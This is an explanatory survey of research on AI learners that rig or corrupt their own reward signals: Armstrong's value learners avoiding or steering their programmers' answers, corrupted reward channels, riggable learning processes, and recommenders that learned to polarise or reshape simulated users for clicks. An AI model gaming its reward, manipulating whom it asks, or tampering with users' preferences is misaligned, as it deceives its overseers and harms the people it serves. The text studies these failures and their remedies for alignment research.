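One possible repair is to treat a person's reaction as evidence about what is worth doing, rather than as the reward itself. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) developed a design of this sort. The learner starts with many candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome, and gives each function a probability of being the right one. It chooses actions by the probability-weighted average. A faked smile should then be useless to the learner, because a smile it has produced itself is poor evidence of what is worth doing.

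Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) showed that such a learner can still gain by controlling what evidence it receives. In his example, the learner considers it equally likely that it should value baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which is right.

Suppose the learner judges every future action by its present 50/50 values. If it asks, it will hear "cake" half the time and bake one cake, which its present values score at 0.5. The other half of the time it will hear "death" and cause three, which they score at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths for a score of 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The mistake is to score later actions by values the learner will no longer hold. Armstrong's corrected rule is to choose the action a that maximises

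Σ over worlds w of P(w | evidence, a) × [Σ over utility functions u of u(w) × P(u is correct | w)]

If the programmers have answered "cake", only cakes now count. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the learner asks.

The corrected rule fails if the learner can predict the answer. If it knows the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth 1 and remaining ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up some utility to have the answer confirmed.

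To rule this out, Armstrong borrowed a rule from probability theory. A rational person's average future belief equals their present one, because someone who expects evidence to raise their confidence should already have raised it. He applied the same rule to values and called it "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. A learner can follow this rule and still avoid information. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which, and a reliable source is about to say that the right value is the hard one. This leaves cake and death at 50% each, so the rule holds. But the learner's expected score falls from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the source. Armstrong therefore required the balance to hold conditional on every fact, but admitted that he did not know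 how to build a learner that met this condition, or whether it was too strict to be useful.

He did know how to build a learner with no stake in its own values. When it switches from utility function u to v, the design adds a correction, so that the score becomes

v − E(v if the switch happens) + E(u if the switch fails)

If the learner expects to score 10 under its old values and 3 under its new ones, it receives an extra 7 after the switch to make up the difference. It still expects 10 in total, so it gains nothing by blocking the change, bringing it about, or learning. Armstrong conceded that such a learner would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and that it might not maintain the machinery that updates its values.

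A learner would not need superintelligence to steer answers in the ways Armstrong listed. It could choose whom to ask, wait until a respondent was tired, ask leading questions, use ambiguous words, or pick between two versions of a moral dilemma that are formally similar but draw different reactions. Slovic and Lichtenstein had shown how much the way a question is asked can unintentionally affect the answer. Armstrong described a questioner with a reason to use this effect deliberately. He took the dilemma from moral philosophy, not from the preference reversal experiments.

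### A reward signal that cannot be trusted

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what happens when the number is wrong. In one of their examples, a program playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. In another, an imaginary house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They also include cases where the learner deceives or improperly influences its supervisor.

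In their model the world consists of states, and each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns the true reward into the one the learner observes:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

In most states the function leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it might turn every true reward into 1. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward a learner loses compared with one that knows which world it is in.

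Their first theorem is that no policy can guarantee good results without some restriction on the corruption. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when baking cakes. The signal is accurate in one possible world and inverted in another, where baking is truly worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower, it earns x per step in the first world and 1 − x in the second. The best policy earns 1 per step in either world, so the robot falls short by at least half a point per step in at least one of them. In general, if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

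Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier. They assumed that designers could guarantee some states against corruption, that at most q of the remaining "risky" states were corrupt, and that the learner could reach any state and stay there. They also assumed that at least half of the risky states were truly worth 0.5 or more. Even so, if q is at least 2, there are families of such worlds in which a learner that maximises observed reward loses an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 20 risky states, that is 0.95 out of a possible 1. A learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one does equally badly under almost any starting beliefs, because it has no way to find out which states are corrupt.

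This happens because a learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so no observation from another state can contradict a falsely high reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist, who approved only after his conversion, is in much the same position.

The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, is to let the learner observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and reports from both give the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. The learner can believe these values, because if either were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt. An ordinary learner observes each state's reward only from that state, so it can rule out only the possibility that both values are false. More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. If the learner can observe every state's reward either from a state guaranteed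 not to be corrupt or from more than 2q different states, it can learn the true reward in finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero. With more than 2q reports, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most q of them are wrong.

Three existing proposals fit this scheme. A machine can infer an expert's values by watching the expert act, learn values from stories, or receive an occasional careful human evaluation of a situation. Everitt and colleagues thought stories and careful evaluations the safest. They also tried a cruder remedy, picking at random among the high-reward states instead of seeking the highest reward, which helps when good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

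The majority vote depends on most viewpoints being sound. Everitt and colleagues found this plausible for faulty sensors, where the fault is tied to a location, but said that an irrational human teacher probably requires different assumptions. If people overprice long shots wherever anyone asks them, adding viewpoints will only repeat the error. The model also assumes that each state has a true reward, which reports can get right or wrong.

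### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong returned to the problem with Leike and other colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies learners that work out their goal while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who asks a parent which career to follow and adopts whatever answer the parent gives.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can earn 10 as a banker and 3 as a doctor (the original figures are 10 and 1). Asking the mother is therefore worth 10 and asking the father 3, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother, regardless of which parent gives better advice. If the payoffs were reversed, the child would ask the father.

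The child would even give up reward to ask the mother. Suppose asking her subtracts 6 from its reward and asking the father subtracts nothing. Asking the mother is still worth 10 − 6 = 4, against 3 for asking the father, so the child asks her. By the banker's standard it then has 4, when asking the father would have left it with 10. By the doctor's standard it has −3, when asking the father would have left it with 3. The child chooses an option that is certainly worse by both of the standards it might adopt, because asking the mother decides which standard applies. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

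An uninfluenceable learner treats the right goal as a fact about the world. Its designers might stipulate, for instance, that the right career is whatever the father would say. In this world he would say "doctor", so the learner becomes a doctor, earns 3, and pays nobody. If it didn't know his answer, it would have a reason to ask him, because his answer is evidence of the right career, but no reason to pay to hear from the mother.

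A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule assigns each possible world a set of probabilities over reward functions, and if for every complete history of actions and observations

P(reward function | history) = Σ over worlds of P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

Experience then changes the learner's beliefs about which world it is in, and the world determines the goal. Unriggability is a weaker property. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction, the average reward function the learner expects to end up with is the same whatever it does, and riggable otherwise. This is close to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics.

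The same child can fall into any of these classes, depending on what it believes about its parents:

| Belief about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to agree on either career | None, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, whatever the other says | Can change the result but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
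| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the result | Riggable |

The middle case fails the stricter test because the parents can disagree. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain that banking is right, which requires banking to be right even in the world where the father would have said "doctor". If the father says "doctor", the child becomes certain that medicine is right in that same world, and no single rule for which career is right can satisfy both requirements.

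Unriggability alone gives little protection. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program whose goal depends on a coin toss. On heads it plays white and scores if white wins, and on tails it plays black and scores if black wins. Before the toss it may press a switch that exchanges the two goals without changing which side it plays. The odds of each goal stay at one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program's expected score is higher if it presses the switch, because it then scores by losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

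The main theorem shows that any learning process that is unriggable, given the learner's beliefs about possible worlds, can be matched by an uninfluenceable process on a larger set of worlds. Some set of beliefs over those worlds predicts exactly the same observations, and the uninfluenceable process gives the same average reward function after every complete history. The set of all deterministic worlds is always large enough. Only the average matters for choosing actions, so the two processes lead to the same behaviour.

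The construction can produce strange goals. When the parents answer independently, the right goal is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor in the world where both say "banker", the reverse where both say "doctor", and half of each where they disagree. After the mother says "banker", the goals in the two remaining worlds average to pure banker, as required. By the same theorem, some uninfluenceable learner would also press the chess switch. An uninfluenceable learner therefore cannot move its goal, but that goal can still be the wrong one.

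Their other central result is that a process is riggable if and only if someone could relabel its reward functions, keeping its structure the same, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. An unriggable learner that maximises its value therefore never makes such a sacrifice. If a riggable learner behaves sensibly, it does so only because of the particular goals it has.

### What the learners did in a small world

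Armstrong and colleagues also proposed a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a goal written in an envelope. If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the machine cannot affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the machine can write its own goal. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the machine on, the machine learns nothing about the goal by writing a letter. In the formal version, designers choose a default policy, and the goal in each world is whatever that policy would have led the learner to adopt.

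To test this, they put a learner on a grid of twelve squares, with money on one side (worth 10 to a banker) and a stethoscope on the other (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step cost 0.1. The father stood one square away and the mother two squares away in the other direction. A learner that had asked nobody gave each career half weight. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer set the correct goal. They trained both kinds of learner 1,000 times each with a standard trial-and-error method.

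| What the parents will say | What the ordinary learner does | What it expects | What it earns by the correct goal | What the counterfactual learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
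| They agree, on either career with equal odds | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner knows what the mother will say but must walk over and hear it before banking earns full credit. In the second, it avoids both parents, because an honest answer would replace half credit for the money with full credit for a stethoscope. Nobody on the grid lies or persuades, and the learner gains only by choosing whom to ask and whether to ask. The learners found these policies by trial and error, so the policies are not just theoretical, but each learner had only 36 possible situations to learn about.

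Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can correct while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Decision research points to another difficulty. By definition, an uninfluenceable process requires the right goal to be a fact about the world before anyone asks. If the mother would form her opinion about banking only while answering, there may be no such fact. The counterfactual version can still be used, since there is an answer to what she would say if asked in a particular way. But a differently worded default question might produce a different answer, so the designers' choice of question partly determines the goal, which was supposed to depend on the mother's preference.

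### Teachers who reward progress

These theorems describe learners that exploit their teachers. Experiments on people who train machines showed that ordinary teaching already gives learners ways to do this, even when they have no influence over what the teacher wants. Mark Ho and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, had people use rewards and punishments to teach a virtual animal which way to go. The teachers used rewards to tell the animal that it had done the right thing, whereas a standard learning program treats each reward as something to collect.

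A learner that treats such a message as a reward can gain by collecting it repeatedly. Suppose a teacher gives +2 when a dog steps onto the right path and −1 when it steps off. The dog gains 1 for every round trip, so stepping on and off forever earns more total reward than walking to the end of the path and stopping. Ho and colleagues found that people's feedback did produce such positive loops. A child would understand what the teacher meant and keep walking, but a program that maximises total reward has no reason to. This is feedback gaming rather than influence, because nobody's preference has changed.

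James MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's feedback on an action also depends on how the learner has been behaving. Participants training a virtual dog judged the same action more favourably when it improved on the dog's earlier attempts than when the dog had been doing as well or better all along. Because teachers stop praising what they have come to expect, an algorithm that assumes an action always earns the same reward would treat fading praise for a correct action as evidence against it. In principle, the algorithm could even gain reward by getting worse and then recovering. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that instead interprets feedback as a judgement of how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour.

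That kind of repair corrects how the learner interprets the teacher but does not remove the learner's incentive to change the teacher. Later theorists addressed that incentive separately.

### Removing the incentive

A causal influence diagram represents a learner's situation as a set of points for its decision, its reward and other relevant factors, with arrows from causes to effects. Designers can use it to look for bad incentives before training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates a test that Tom Everitt and others had devised for whether a learner has an "instrumental control incentive" over some part of the world, such as a user's opinions. One imagines that the learner could choose its effect on the opinions separately from all its other effects, and asks whether that choice would matter to its reward. It can matter only if the arrows run from the decision to the opinions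 and on to the reward. Without such a path, the learner may still change people's opinions, but it gains nothing by doing so.

In such a drawing of the child's problem, the riggable case has arrows from the child's policy to the history of questions and answers, and from there to the reward function. In the uninfluenceable case, the world sets the reward function directly and no arrow reaches it from the policy.

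Designers often cannot remove the dangerous route, because a useful assistant inevitably affects what people think. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed changing the training objective instead. Designers mark some part of the world as delicate, meaning that the learner should not try to control it, and choose a baseline action. They then score each action in a modified model of the world, where the action has its real effects along permitted routes but the delicate part behaves as it would have under the baseline. The method builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of path-specific causal effects.

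Suppose an assistant gives either a careful answer or a flattering one, and the user rates it today and again tomorrow. The careful answer gets 6 on both days. The flattering one gets 5 today, but the user develops a taste for praise and gives it 9 tomorrow. If the ratings are simply added, the flattering answer scores higher, 14 to 12. A path-specific objective treats the user's tastes as delicate and uses the careful answer as the baseline. It replaces tomorrow's 9 with the 6 that a user with unchanged tastes would have given, so the flattering answer totals 11 and the careful one scores higher.

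Now suppose the user already enjoys flattery and gives it 7 today. Even with tomorrow's rating held at 6, flattery still wins by 13 to 12. Under this objective, the assistant gains nothing by cultivating a taste for praise, but it will still serve a taste that already exists. The method therefore addresses feedback influence but not rater bias. Users' tastes may also still change, because the method removes only the reward for changing them.

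A practical objection is that nobody has the causal model the calculation requires. The designers need to know what a user would have thought tomorrow if the assistant had answered differently today, which they can never observe. They can rerun a simulation of a robot in a grid, but for a person they would have to predict how opinions form, and an error in the prediction would restore the incentive to influence them. They also have to decide which changes in a person count as delicate. Teaching someone arithmetic changes what they believe, and few people would want to train an assistant to get no reward for that.

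Another objection is that the theory assumes a far-sighted learner. Armstrong and colleagues give their learner full knowledge of the probabilities and look for the best policy over the whole interaction. In standard RLHF, a fixed reward model scores one answer at a time, so an answer gets no extra reward for making the user like praise more later. This does rule out learning a long-term strategy to change a rater's views within a single round of training.

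But short-sightedness is only a partial defence. The child who chose between two parents rigged the result with a single action. An answer that misleads a rater about its quality can be rewarded just as quickly, if the rater believes it before giving the rating. Developers also collect new comparisons and retrain, so a later reward model can learn from people whose views an earlier model has shaped.

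## 2003 to 2023: recommender systems that learned from clicks and influenced their users

Recommender systems learned from people's reactions, and retrained on new ones, years before chat assistants did. Critics objected that clicks and watch time are poor evidence of what people want, which could be true even if nobody's tastes ever changed. A separate objection was that recommendations change the people whose responses the system records, which could happen even if every click expressed a sincere wish.

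### Clicks as evidence of what people want

Social networks rank posts by predicting engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response to a tweet, including replies, retweets and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. Ranking by engagement treats people's revealed preferences as their real ones.

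Companies could ask people what they like, and many used to. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that the industry has largely abandoned systems that draw on people's ratings, because they predicted behaviour less well. That test favours behavioural data, since past clicks may well be the best guide to the next click even if a rating is a better guide to what someone is glad to have seen.

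Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, objected to the whole approach of learning only from what users do, which they compared to behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour. They wanted developers to listen to what users say about the items, the control they want over the results, and their perception of the system. One of their examples is a recommender that helps people become healthier or fitter. A record of what someone eats now is little help in working out what they should eat to reach that goal.

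### A user with two minds

Suppose a party guest empties a bowl of crisps without thinking. The host could reasonably conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this problem in which the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

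In the model, a user looks at one item after another. An impulsive self reacts first. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, it gains nothing more but keeps paying W until the impulsive self lets go. This gives

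average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula the first term covers the items the user was interested in, and the second covers the ones that followed. If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. Setting v = 2 and W = 1 gives these cases:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Value of a session |
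|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions lengthen from five items to eight in both the second and third rows, but the user loses more than half the value in one and gains value in the other. A platform that records only session length can't tell these cases apart. In the last row, a session would run to 14 items and be worth −4, so the user stays away. Kleinberg and his colleagues prove that if p is the only thing a platform can change, sessions are longest exactly where their value to the user reaches zero. Here that happens at p = 5/6, with ten items. The platform sees engagement rise steadily up to that point, and beyond it the user quits.

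Appealing to impulse isn't always bad, since content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, say as 2 + 0.8p, the value of a session climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls, while sessions keep getting longer until p is nearly 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value over only part of the range. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content to food, where refilling a salad bowl because guests keep eating from it does no harm.

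The model is theoretical, with no data from real users, and it assumes that people can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them. Kleinberg and his colleagues also choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the actual ones. That fits the regret many people feel after an evening of scrolling, but behaviour alone can't establish it. Clicking and answering a survey are two ways of eliciting a preference, and they can produce different rankings of the same posts, much as choosing and pricing did for the casino gamblers. In both cases, the disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

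### Facebook's reactions and Twitter's timeline

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" by giving more weight to comments, reactions and shares, and less to passive viewing. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook's own researchers thought the change was rewarding outrage. According to the Washington Post, the ranking had counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. These findings reached the public through journalists, and outside researchers couldn't rerun the analysis.

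Milli and her colleagues collected their data from users' browsers, so they could check their own results. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

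The chronological list matters because earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, which might only show that people follow angry accounts. Comparing two lists for the same person removes most of that explanation. The differences, measured in standard deviations, were as follows:

| What participants judged | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
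| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so by that measure they prefer it. But when asked, people said they liked its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they liked its political tweets less. The gaps are modest, except for the gap in anger in political tweets, which is large by the standards of such studies. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, and the pattern was broadly the same.

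They next tried asking users what they wanted, as *Behaviorism is Not Enough* had recommended. From about twenty tweets per person, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. People who reflect on what they want may still want to hear that their opponents are wrong, so asking them doesn't remove bias. Breaking ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones did better, because it reduced hostility without filling the list with tweets from the reader's own side.

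About half of that pool came from Twitter's own ranking, so the researchers can't say what people would choose from everything on the site. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, so the algorithm also shapes the chronological list. The comparison may therefore understate the algorithm's effects over years, which the second objection to recommenders concerns.

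### Ratings that move towards the prediction

In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues tested whether a recommender's predictions affect the opinions it collects. They used MovieLens, a website that predicts how many stars a user will give a film. Users re-rated films while the site displayed a prediction beside each one. The experimenters had raised or lowered some of these predictions. Users' new ratings shifted towards the displayed number, whether or not it was accurate. Users could still sense that something was wrong with a system that altered its predictions.

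In 2013 Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with people who had only just formed an opinion. Participants saw the rating a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give a television programme, which the experimenters had in fact set or altered. They then watched the programme and rated it immediately. Higher predictions led to higher ratings, and larger alterations produced larger shifts. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. People seem partly to treat a recommender's prediction as information, unlike the Social Security number that had moved students' prices even though it plainly had nothing to do with the gamble.

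Neither experiment shows that people's tastes changed. Someone who gives a programme four stars instead of three may have enjoyed it more, or may have been unsure how to turn a vague liking into stars and used the number on the screen. Hardly any time passed between the prediction and the rating. But even a shift in reporting causes trouble for a system that learns from ratings. Suppose a user would give a film three stars unprompted, and the site predicts four. If the prediction pulls the rating up to 3.5, the measured error halves, the site appears more accurate than it is, and the 3.5 becomes training data.

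### Two kinds of feedback loop

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a recommender as a cycle in which users' responses produce data, the data train a model, and the model chooses what users see next. Errors can build up through this cycle in two ways, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that researchers call both "feedback loops".

In the first kind, the user stays the same and only the record becomes inaccurate. Suppose a man enjoys jazz and folk equally and plays half the songs of each that a service offers him. In the first week it happens to offer eight jazz songs and two folk songs, so he plays four and one. A system that counts plays would overestimate his liking for jazz, scoring it four times as high as folk, and offer him more of it. Dividing plays by offers corrects the error, giving one half for each. The method in *Breaking Feedback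 Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) is a much more general adjustment for what the system chose to show. It treats the user's true preferences as a fixed cause of every rating, so there are always true preferences to recover. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, likewise try to separate ratings that reflect a person's "intrinsic" preference from ratings that the recommender brought about, using a single snapshot of the data.

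In the second kind, the man comes to love jazz because he hears so much of it. If he now plays six of every eight jazz songs he is offered, dividing plays by offers gives 75%, which is an accurate measure of his present taste. The data contain no error to correct. The only questions left are whether he would have come to love jazz otherwise, and whether that matters.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how people respond to repetition. In models of echo chambers, seeing more of something makes people want more of it. Boredom has the opposite effect, as *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) notes, since a listener who has had enough jazz wants something else. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) defines a runaway loop as one in which the strength of a user's interests grows without limit, and shows that certain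 kinds of random variation in those interests prevent it. These mathematical results show that both outcomes are possible, but not which one describes people.

Simulations can follow such loops for longer than most experiments. Allison Chaney and colleagues found in 2018 that simulated users' choices became more alike without serving them better. Barlacchi (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated the process with data from an online shop and a music service. When he held users' reliance on recommendations fixed, the variety of things each user consumed fell over time with every type of recommender he tried. A snapshot can mislead, because simulated users who relied more on recommendations appeared to consume a wider variety.

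### When a system gains by changing its users

The drift described so far could be a side effect that doesn't benefit the recommender. Whether a system learns to cause drift depends on how developers train it, and Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training choices can change this without anyone intending it.

Krueger and his colleagues consider a news recommender that developers score on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it predicts better or because its users become easier to predict, either because the unpredictable ones leave or because those who stay develop stronger interests. Krueger and his colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. If developers train the recommender only on the present click, it gets no credit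 for making future clicks more predictable. They call the incentive to do so hidden when it exists but the recommender behaves as though it didn't.

To test whether an incentive stays hidden, they designed a small game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating costs half a point immediately and brings one point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages half a point more per round than one that always defects, but a learner trained only on the present round should defect. Simple learners defected almost every time.

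The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique in which developers train many learners in parallel and periodically replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still learned only from its immediate reward, but in large populations the learners often ended up cooperating. Those that happened to cooperate scored higher because they were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation, so the selection step kept them. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, came to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it was often cooperating again when it received the reward for having cooperated a round earlier.

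Krueger and his colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulated news service, where showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it and users came back more often when the top article suited them better. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. They stress that they built this influence into the simulation, so the result concerns how much the training method exploits it. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the effects of its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the game but not in the news service.

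When companies test several ranking algorithms on live users and keep the one with the best retention, they could favour one that makes users more predictable, even if each algorithm looks only one click ahead. Short-sighted training is therefore a weaker safeguard for RLHF as well. Krueger and colleagues noted that the issue can arise whenever developers train on human feedback, because changing people's preferences is one way to make them easier to satisfy.

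Some recommenders have an explicit incentive to influence users' preferences, because their developers use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say that a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

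They tested this with a simulated service that makes 30 political recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user on the strong left begins with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on field research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users click more on their own side's. An example with invented figures shows how a recommender could gain clicks from this effect. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from this user on average. If showing eight right-wing articles first raised the user's chance of clicking left-wing ones to 60%, and the other 22 articles were left-wing, the average total would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.6 = 14.

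The algorithm learned this on its own. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their leanings, then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, mostly got centrist articles. The algorithm also used the strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on. A simpler method, which recommended ten articles at random and then kept to the most successful source, got about as many clicks. The polarising strategy therefore added few clicks, but training still produced it each time.

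Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that several existing remedies for tampering do not carry over to recommenders. Some, such as the counterfactual learner of Armstrong and colleagues, protect a learner's measure of success. A recommender's measure is already fixed, because a click always scores the same. But the user is part of the world the recommender acts on, and changing the user is one more way to cause clicks. Developers could instead score each recommendation by the clicks it would have earned from the user with their original interests, but then someone who took up politics on their own would keep getting a feed designed for their old interests.

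### Estimating the change before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way around that difficulty. Developers would train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to infer each user's current preferences and predict how they will change. Before releasing a new recommender, they would test it on these simulated users and compare the resulting preference changes with changes they regard as safe.

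Carroll and his colleagues judged safety by two standards, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random, which they called natural preference shifts. They then scored the items users chose by how much the users would have valued them under each set of preferences.

For the test they invented users whose tastes are directions on a circle. All the users began near 130 degrees. Around 80 and 270 degrees their choices became less random, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. The table gives the totals over a simulated period, with the three scores weighted equally:

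| Recommender | Engagement, by preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Far-sighted, rewarded on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender earned the most engagement, but its users would have found its choices worthless by their original standards. The short-sighted one, which had no incentive to change its users, still moved them in the same direction, though less far. Rewarding all three scores lowered the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30% and removed most of the drift. The method also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on the estimated model of users instead of the simulated users themselves. When they then tested it on the simulated users, the penalised version scored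 15.52 and the ordinary one 3.36.

A random feed is an odd way to define natural preference change, since nobody's tastes develop that way. Carroll and his colleagues offer it as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, and admit that it will also penalise harmless changes. The designers still have to decide which changes are acceptable, as they did when they marked a user's opinions as "delicate" in a path-specific objective. The method also requires an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices, because nobody can observe the preferences directly. Carroll and his colleagues cite research on how actions create preferences, and concede that even a model in which preferences change may be too simple.

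Krueger, Kasirzadeh, Carroll and their colleagues all used simulated users programmed to be open to influence. Carroll's group say that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to influence users, and that real settings may differ. These studies are good evidence that learning algorithms find and use such influence where it exists, but they can't show how much of it exists. Carroll's group wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders shift preferences in undesirable ways in practice.

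### What happened when real feeds changed

Researchers have struggled to find measurable effects of recommender systems on lasting attitudes, though some people think the influence is obvious. In *Constructive Alignment*, which connects this debate to research on constructed preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026) write that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend.

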